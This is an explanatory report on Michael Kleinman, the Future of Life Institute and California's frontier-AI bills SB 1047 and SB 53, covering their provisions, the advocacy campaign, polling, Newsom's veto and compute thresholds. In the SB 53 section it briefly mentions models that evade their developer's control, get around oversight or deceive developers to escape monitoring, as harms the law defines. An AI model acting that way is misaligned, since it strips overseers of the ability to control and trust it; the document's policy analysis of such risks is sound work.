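# Michael Kleinman, the Future of Life Institute and California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

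## Michael Kleinman, the Future of Life Institute and the two bills

Michael Kleinman is Head of U.S. Policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. FLI backed two bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have made developers of the most capable AI models write and follow safety plans, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest of those developers publish how they manage the most serious risks.

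Kleinman's earliest known statements on these bills are about SB 53. During the fight over SB 1047, FLI's executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, spoke for the organization publicly.

### From aid work to AI policy

Kleinman studied at Yale and Harvard Law School and began his career in humanitarian work. He was an aid worker in Afghanistan, Sudan and Iraq, according to his biography on the Future of Life Institute's website (*Michael Kleinman*). He also founded and ran Orange Door Research, a company that collected survey data for the United Nations and the World Bank in countries affected by conflict. At Humanity United, a foundation, he oversaw grants in West Africa, according to an older Amnesty International USA profile (*Michael Kleinman*).

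Kleinman moved into technology work at Amnesty, where, as Senior Director of Tech and Human Rights, he led work on online harassment, content moderation, surveillance and generative AI. According to 3 Sided Cube, a digital agency that interviewed him for its podcast, he was also the main contact between the worldwide Amnesty movement and companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft. *A collaborative and creative step to address overly broad NDAs*, published by OpenGlobalRights, describes a two-day workshop he took part in in April 2022, when he was director of Amnesty's Silicon Valley Initiative. The workshop covered the surveillance of activists and the sweeping non-disclosure agreements that large technology companies use. SB 53 later addressed a closely related problem, whistleblower protection.

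He moved from Amnesty to the AI policy team at Meta, which owns Facebook and develops large AI models, and then to FLI.

The date of that last move is uncertain because neither biography gives it. Kleinman first appeared on the 3 Sided Cube podcast in December 2022, and he still held the Amnesty job when he returned for a second appearance. He was at FLI by the end of July 2025. *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, an issue of the Future of Life Institute newsletter dated 1 August 2025 in its archive, gives his title as Head of U.S. Policy.

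The Future of Life Institute's page *Landon Klein* lists Klein, Kleinman's apparent predecessor, as Director of U.S. Policy. The page is undated, so it does not show when Kleinman took charge of FLI's U.S. policy work.

The gap matters because Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Kleinman could have been at Amnesty, Meta or FLI during that campaign, and nothing in his biographies indicates that he was at Meta then.

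Kleinman still held the FLI post in November 2026, when he welcomed the midterm election results as a victory for candidates who had run on regulating AI (Kleinman, 2026, *Statement*).

### What FLI wants and how it works

FLI was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, though much of its work is closer to campaigning. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told U.S. senators that it works through policy research, advocacy, grant-making and educational outreach. In 2017 it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI research. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

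FLI opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including through concentration of power, and favors AI that solves "real human problems", according to a short summary on its *Past volunteers* page and others. It asks for much more than either California bill contained. In March 2025 it sent the Trump administration a list of proposals, including mandatory "off-switches" and a targeted moratorium on AI systems that nobody could control, which FLI's *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan* summarizes. In October 2025 it released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported the early response, and by the end of November more than 120,000 people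 had signed.

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 contained a ban of that kind. FLI's *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech* described SB 1047 as "light-touch" because it would write into law the safety testing that major companies already claimed to do. In March 2025, FLI proposed a whistleblower program and mandatory reports of security incidents, and SB 53 has provisions on both subjects. These are the largest overlap between the bills and FLI's wider program. An opponent could fairly ask whether FLI saw the bills as first steps toward something stricter. FLI did expect more legislation after the veto, which its newsletter called "only the beginning".

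The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tries to influence law in several ways, most directly by advising lawmakers in writing. In June 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, FLI's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) gave the U.S. Senate recommendations on subjects including testing advanced systems, legal liability, export controls, autonomous weapons and deepfakes. FLI also brings officials and experts together, and in 2025 it helped organize a forum on AI security in Washington that more than 100 congressional and agency staff attended. Its grants include $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for an 18-month project on how AI could worsen nuclear, biological and cyber risks.

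FLI also puts public pressure on companies through its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI developers. In the summer 2025 edition, six reviewers assessed seven companies, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. A year later, seven reviewers used 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on public documents and reporting, supplemented by a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. A low grade can therefore reflect poor disclosure as well as poor practice. Penalizing poor disclosure partly suits a group that wants transparency laws, but it limits what the grades can prove about safety inside a company.

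FLI also addresses voters by funding online video creators, running advertisements and asking its readers to contact their representatives. FLI's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) included a form for telling Congress to oppose preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law.

The Future of Life Institute targeted California well before SB 1047. An undated hiring notice for its Director of U.S. Policy listed getting states to adopt AI policy among the job's first duties, "with an initial focus on California and its legislature". The notice probably dates from 2022, since it mentions a revision of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons that the department completed in January 2023. Landon Klein, who later held that title, had been principal consultant to the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee.

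### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Both bills deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate software, so a legislator cannot regulate it by its use, as one might with a medical device. Before training ends, no one can know exactly what a model will be able to do. Wiener's bills therefore identified these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, which a developer can estimate in advance.

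The compute threshold in both is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, where a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

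Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens of text (1.7 × 10^13) takes about 10^26 operations. If an advanced chip common in 2024 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. Very few organizations could pay for that when Wiener wrote the bills, so the threshold excluded small companies and most university research, which was much of its appeal. SB 1047 combined the threshold with a test of training cost, and SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

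The computation threshold is a rough proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so over time a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. It can also cover a large model that poses little risk. Aguirre told the Associated Press in 2024 that such measures were among the best thresholds available "for now".

### Why a state would regulate them

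AI models are used across state lines, and national safety rules would normally come from Congress, but Congress had passed no general law on frontier models when either bill reached Newsom. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) say in *The State of State AI Law* that, in the absence of such a law, state legislators wanted to protect their own residents and thought their rules might become national standards in practice.

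California has a better chance of that than other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. When it announced the signing of SB 53, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. It also reported that California had 15.7% of U.S. AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8% for Texas. The announcement promotes the state's industry, but AI companies are in fact concentrated there. A developer that must write a safety document for California has little reason to write a different one for another state.

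Congress could still take away states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as the Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* reported. This meant California could still pursue SB 53.

### How a bill becomes law in California

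California's legislature has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A Senate bill starts in the Senate, where one or more policy committees that cover its subject hear testimony on it. The bill's author often accepts changes in exchange for votes. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the appropriations committee, which can stop it without a vote of the full Senate. A bill that clears its committees goes to the full Senate, where an ordinary bill needs 21 votes to pass.

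The Assembly then repeats these steps with its own committees and a threshold of 41 votes on the floor. If it amends the bill, the Senate must vote again to accept the changes. The text that reaches the governor can therefore differ a good deal from the one introduced, and an organization's support or opposition in the spring may concern provisions that have been removed by August.

California's governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. He has about a month to decide on bills that arrive at the end of the year's session. The AI Safety Newsletter noted that Newsom had until 12 October 2025 to decide on SB 53. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it last did so around 1980. Newsom's veto therefore ended SB 1047 in practice, and Wiener had to start again with a new bill.

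An outside group can sponsor a bill or register its support. A sponsor promotes the bill together with its author, and may propose the idea, help draft the text, find witnesses and negotiate over amendments. A registered supporter need only put its support on record, usually in a letter to a committee, whose staff then list the group in their analysis of the bill. Some supporters also campaign hard. FLI was not a sponsor of SB 1047. In its newsletter after the veto, FLI thanked Wiener, "the bill's sponsors" and other supporters, including readers who had answered FLI's call to action.

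### Timeline, February 2024 to October 2025

The Future of Life Institute first showed public interest in SB 1047 in an unsigned newsletter of 5 July 2024, headlined "California Pushes for AI Legislation". Aguirre became the institute's named advocate that September, with an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the interview with the Associated Press. According to a California State Senate press release from Wiener's office, Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto to advise on rules for frontier models. Wiener drew on the group's work for SB 53.

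By mid-2025 several people were speaking for FLI on state regulation. Tegmark, policy director Mark Brakel and chief government affairs officer Jason Van Beek all commented on the federal moratorium, and Kleinman discussed the Senate vote with the magazine *Fast Company*. SB 53 was signed exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047, as LexisNexis' *CA's New AI Safety Law & More* (2025) pointed out. Kleinman gave FLI's response four days later in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025).

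| Date | Event | Who spoke for FLI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | No known statement |
| July 2024 | SB 1047 is before the Assembly | Unsigned newsletter |
| Late August 2024 | The legislature passes SB 1047 | Unsigned newsletter |
| September 2024 | Newsom weighs the bill and vetoes it on the 29th | Aguirre |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | No known statement |
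| March 2025 | Newsom's expert group publishes a draft report | Unsigned newsletter |
| July 2025 | The U.S. Senate rejects the moratorium on state AI laws | Van Beek, Tegmark, Brakel and Kleinman |
| September 2025 | The legislature passes SB 53 and Newsom signs it on the 29th | No known statement before October |
| 3 October 2025 | FLI responds to the signing | Kleinman |

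## SB 1047: the 2024 safety bill, the institute's campaign and the veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, prepare to shut them down and answer to the state attorney general if something went wrong. Wiener amended it heavily before the legislature passed it in late August 2024, 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Some of the best-known complaints about the bill concern provisions that his amendments had removed.

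### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on additional data, would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. No model available in August 2024 reached the threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's explainer on the bill, *SB 1047*.

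The duties were meant to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

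Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down fully, and write and adopt its own safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm that might follow if somebody later modified the model, and when it would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

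Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and a court applying it could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

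From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report to the attorney general any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which are enough to run a copy) or a critical failure of safety controls. The bill would have barred companies from retaliating against employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took concerns about a dangerous model to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, even if the company had broken no law.

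If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also seek damages.

The Future of Life Institute wrote in its explainer that developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat. This was nearly right, but under the final text, retaliating against a whistleblower could bring a separate penalty under the Labor Code. The institute correctly added that a court could order a developer to fix a dangerous model before any harm occurred.

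### FLI's part in the campaign

Kleinman has made no known public statement on SB 1047. FLI's case for the bill came from Aguirre and unsigned institute documents.

In April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill listed FLI as a supporter and quoted at length from its letter, which asked for a tougher bill. FLI wanted Wiener to drop the $500 million damage minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, because preliminary tests could hardly establish how much damage a model might do. It also asked for independent audits and for limits on private donors' influence over CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill proposed for researchers and startups. The damage minimum stayed, but the bill came to require annual audits. FLI's letter may have helped with that change, since the committee's staff took up the idea in the same analysis.

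Senate records list FLI as a supporter of SB 1047, but the support list that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee compiled in June does not include it. FLI promoted the bill all summer, so it probably did not send that committee a new letter.

In early July, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *California Pushes for AI Legislation* argued that SB 1047 could set a national precedent. Later that month FLI promoted a favorable poll, and on 20 August its outreach team published an explainer. Once the bill reached Newsom, FLI paid for a full-page advertisement addressed to him, which ended "Protect the public. Protect innovation. Sign SB1047 today."

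In late September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published Aguirre's article urging Newsom to sign. "For AI to be sustainable, it must be safe," he wrote, and the Future of Life Institute repeated the passage in its newsletter. Like the advertisement, the article presented the bill as good for the industry, which was a sensible pitch to a governor worried about driving AI companies away.

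### What the polls measured

The poll FLI promoted came from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. On 9 July 2024 it surveyed 1,000 Californians online, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reported 59% in favor, 20% against and 22% unsure. The question included arguments from both sides, among them the opponents' claims that supporters were fearmongering and that small and open-source developers would suffer most.

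Support was weaker when respondents were asked how their own legislators should vote: 47% said for the bill, 15% said against it and 38% were not sure. Republicans favored the bill by only 44% to 33%. In the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), Aguirre nevertheless described voters as "united" behind it.

A differently worded poll produced the opposite result a month later. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Respondents had first read that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. They read no argument for the bill. The claim about startups was misleading, because the bill did not cover companies that spent less than its dollar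 thresholds. The American Prospect attributed the poll to the Chamber of Commerce and quoted a Democratic strategist, unconnected with the bill, who called the question badly biased.

The best evidence comes from a September poll, because a critic of the bill, Dean Ball, helped write the questions. Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, worked on them with the AI Policy Institute. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reported that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support fell to 48% and opposition rose to 33% when the pollsters named prominent people and organizations on each side.

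FLI's 59% is therefore a sound measure of how Californians reacted to a short, fairly balanced description. FLI was less careful with another figure. In July it reported that 77% of Californians supported mandatory safety testing, but by late August its *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk* cited 77% support for "the rules SB 1047 puts forth", a much broader claim.

### Lost innovation, open models and speculative risks

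Many opponents expected the bill to drive AI work out of California. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would flee and take their tax revenue with them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, argued in an August commentary that the bill would hurt universities, the public sector and small companies. The business lobby CalChamber publicized her commentary.

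Wiener replied that the duties applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, as Fortune (2024) reported. This answers the claim that startups would have to comply better than it answers the worry that large developers would become more cautious about sharing models on which startups build. The threat that companies would leave California was hard to believe, since the bill applied to companies doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters. Several researchers at leading AI companies scoffed at the idea when The American Prospect asked about it.

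The objection about open models was more serious. Once a developer publishes an open model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer can't shut those copies down. Li and others therefore feared that the shutdown requirement would make open release impossible. Wiener responded by limiting key requirements to models that the developer controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). FLI's explainer also cited this exemption.

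That settled the shutdown question, but a developer might still be liable for what others did with a modified copy. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing a dangerous model's weights was careless, though Brookings added that existing negligence law might already lead to the same result. The bill would not have affected most open models, but it could have deterred a company from openly releasing a very capable one.

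Other critics thought the dangers were speculative. The Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, complained that the bill favored hypothetical existential risks over demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also said the science of AI safety was still at an early stage. Researchers from several California universities called forecasting AI risk unscientific.

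The committee's staff answered that leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies had warned of extinction. In a reply to Li, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, called the bill technically sound, though he would have preferred federal rules (Bengio, 2024). Expert warnings are a reason to take a risk seriously, but they do not establish how large it is. Wiener's argument was more modest and more persuasive. He told the committee that tests had found warning signs in existing models, and that nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in much larger ones without testing them. Lofgren's point about immature science still mattered, because a weak test can miss a real danger.

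### Aguirre's charge of disinformation

When FLI released its poll in July, Aguirre said there was a "massive, ongoing disinformation effort" against the bill, led by people and companies with a financial interest in avoiding regulation. In September Brookings compared four prominent claims by opponents with the text of the bill.

| Opponents' claim | What the bill provided | Later change |
|---|---|---|
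| Developers must prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance", which expressly did not mean certainty | "Reasonable care" |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury only for knowingly false statements | Civil liability in place of perjury |
| The shutdown duty would kill open models | Ambiguous wording on models outside a developer's control | Duty limited to models the developer controls |
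| The bill covers startups and academics | Duties only above a very high computing threshold | Cost test of $100 million added |

Brookings judged the claim about open models ambiguous and the other three wrong. Some of the false claims came from investors with money at stake. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the claim about jail, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of how much it cost.

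Disinformation usually means deliberate falsehood, though, and Brookings did not show intent or coordination. Academics made some of the same mistakes. The perjury claim also had a basis, because earlier drafts required developers to certify safety under penalty of perjury. Opponents were wrong to say that an honest mistake could count as perjury.

Critics also won amendments because some of their complaints were sound. According to Brookings, the May version left the original developer liable even if another company altered its model indefinitely. The Senate committee's staff had found the April draft "arguably overly vague", though they also corrected the industry coalition for misreading it. Anthropic obtained an amendment that largely prevented the attorney general from suing over careless practices before harm was imminent. Brookings considered this the most important change and thought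 it significantly weakened the bill.

Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) remained opposed, writing in late August that no amount of fine-tuning could fix what was "broken at its core". Aguirre had good evidence of widespread misinformation, some of it from interested parties, but not of a single disinformation campaign behind the opposition.

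### Newsom's veto and FLI's response

Newsom heard from both sides until he made his decision. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking him to approve the bill, while the Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song asking for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Elon Musk supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and former U.S. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

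Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, chiefly because he thought a model's size and cost were poor measures of its danger. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not they were deployed in high-risk settings.

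Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not accept that the risks were imaginary. He also accepted that the state might have to act alone. But he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, and he brought in outside experts to help develop them.

His argument closely resembled the industry coalition's claim in April that the bill's coverage was both too broad and too narrow. Both parts of the argument have some merit, but they support different conclusions. If small models can be just as dangerous, that is a reason to cover more of them, not to leave the large ones unregulated. The complaint about high-risk settings applies better to harms such as an unfair loan decision than to help with a biological weapon, where the danger comes from what the model can do for anyone with access to it.

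In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) called the veto "incredibly disappointing" and said the bill simply held companies to safety testing they had already promised to do. The companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test models before release, partly with independent experts, but the bill asked for considerably more than Aguirre suggested. It would also have required annual compliance audits and 72-hour reports to a state official, and set penalties tied to training costs, none of which the companies had agreed to.

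Aguirre also said that the lobbying could reasonably mean only that the companies believed they should be accountable to no one. That does not follow, because a company could accept safety rules and still prefer federal ones, or want clearer terms, as Anthropic did. He gave no estimate to support his claim that the veto "massively" increased the likelihood of an AI disaster. FLI conceded in its statement that the amendments had addressed "reasonable concerns".

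### The dispute over compute thresholds

Aguirre had been more measured about the compute threshold itself. In *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News, he called it "a legitimate criticism" that such thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted. But he defended them as a provisional measure and suspected that some opponents were really trying to avoid any regulation. In the same article, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued for basing scrutiny on a model's effect on society.

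The best argument for a compute threshold is that regulators can use it to decide where to look first. *(Training) Compute Thresholds (2024)* recommends using one to trigger further evaluation, not as the only basis for regulation. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer that cuts it to escape the rules will probably end up with a less capable model. SB 1047 partly followed this approach. Its threshold determined who had to test, and its ban on release depended on the risk that remained. But above the threshold, the bill also required audits, security measures and a written protocol, even if the tests found nothing alarming.

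Gains in efficiency strengthen the criticism. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, ABC News reported that developers were already doing more with smaller models that needed less computing power. Newsom worried mainly about small, specialized models, but if efficiency kept improving, leading general-purpose models could also fall below the 10^26 threshold.

Starting in 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower the bill's threshold for training operations, but not its $100 million minimum training cost. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A model trained with half as many operations would cost about $69 million, so the bill would not cover it, however low the agency set the threshold.

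The April draft had a better way to cover powerful models trained with less computing. It included any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The industry coalition complained that nobody could tell what this meant in practice, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff agreed that the draft did not establish who would choose the benchmarks. The final bill left the clause out, which made its coverage clearer but removed the only provision that could have reached those models.

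## SB 53: the 2025 transparency law and Kleinman's statement on it

SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047. It requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Wiener drew on Newsom's expert group in developing the bill, then made concessions to opponents in the last weeks of the session.

### From the expert report to the signing

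Newsom's Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models released its final report on 17 June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It also found that evidence of AI models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown since the March draft.

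At that point, SB 53 was a modest bill that protected whistleblowers and revived SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), but that vote doesn't show how much support the transparency rules had, because Wiener didn't add them until July.

The July version of the bill was stricter than the eventual law. It would have required developers to report serious incidents to the attorney general, allowed the attorney general to change which companies the law covered, and given contractors whistleblower protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed adding annual independent audits from 2030 and exempting companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

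By 5 September Wiener had given up much of this. A second analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes and says they were made "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits, the attorney general's power to redefine the law's coverage, and the protection for contractors. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would send assessments of models they used only internally to a state office in confidence, instead of publishing them as the July version had required.

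Other changes broadened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that defined a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50, and by requiring limited disclosures from smaller companies above the compute threshold. Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the final amendments with interested groups and Newsom's administration, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

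The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, the Senate accepted the changes 29–8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The working group's leaders said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, as quoted in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

### What developers must do

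The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning. A company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

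Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
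- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition's oversight condition probably excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model through each step, however much damage the attack does, because the criminal is overseeing the model. SB 1047 covered models that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack, and the July version of SB 53 covered models that could assist in one.

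SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what the company does in response, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

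The law requires each company to set its own thresholds and keep to them, but does not specify how safe a model must be. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach in the bill's findings, stating that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

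Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security information, but must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand a developer's unredacted safety protocol, and SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

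All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the July version of the bill counted any unauthorized access. A developer could therefore have no duty under this provision to tell the state that a foreign government had stolen its most powerful model. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

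The whistleblower rules are stronger, but they protect only a small group, called covered employees. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

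SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting violations of law, including violations of SB 53.

### SB 53 and SB 1047 compared

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
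|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies earning over $500 million |
| Main duty | Test models, take reasonable care and withhold any that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
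| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who handle critical safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The fines differ enormously in size. For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue:

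$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002, or 0.2%

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The final text of SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of about $10 million for a first violation and about $30 million for a later one if the model cost $100 million to train. Those penalties are ten and thirty times SB 53's maximum, and they would have increased with the model's training cost.

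SB 53's fine is easier to incur, however, because it requires no harm or imminent threat, unlike SB 1047's large penalties. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a document, missing a reporting deadline, making a materially misleading statement about its risks or breaking its own framework. Several violations could mean several fines. The clause that sets these fines names only large frontier developers, so it sets none for smaller companies that ignore their duties.

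SB 53 also drops the minimum training cost, so it covers a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations even if the training is cheap. But no agency can lower the compute threshold as AI advances. The Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and they take effect only if the Legislature passes them.

### SB 53 in practice

The law took effect in January 2026, and the first official reports under it are due from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will then begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. By that date, the Department of Technology must also deliver its first recommendations on what the law should cover.

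These summaries will combine and anonymize the reports, and the law exempts the originals from public records requests. Readers may learn how many incidents the state reviewed but not which companies had them. A low count could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that incidents such as a theft of model weights fell outside the law's definition.

The frameworks and transparency reports are the parts of SB 53 that outsiders can check company by company. Several leading developers had voluntarily published similar documents before the law passed, so the documents' existence is only weak evidence of its effect. A better test is whether companies now disclose more than before and keep commitments that competition would otherwise have pushed them to drop.

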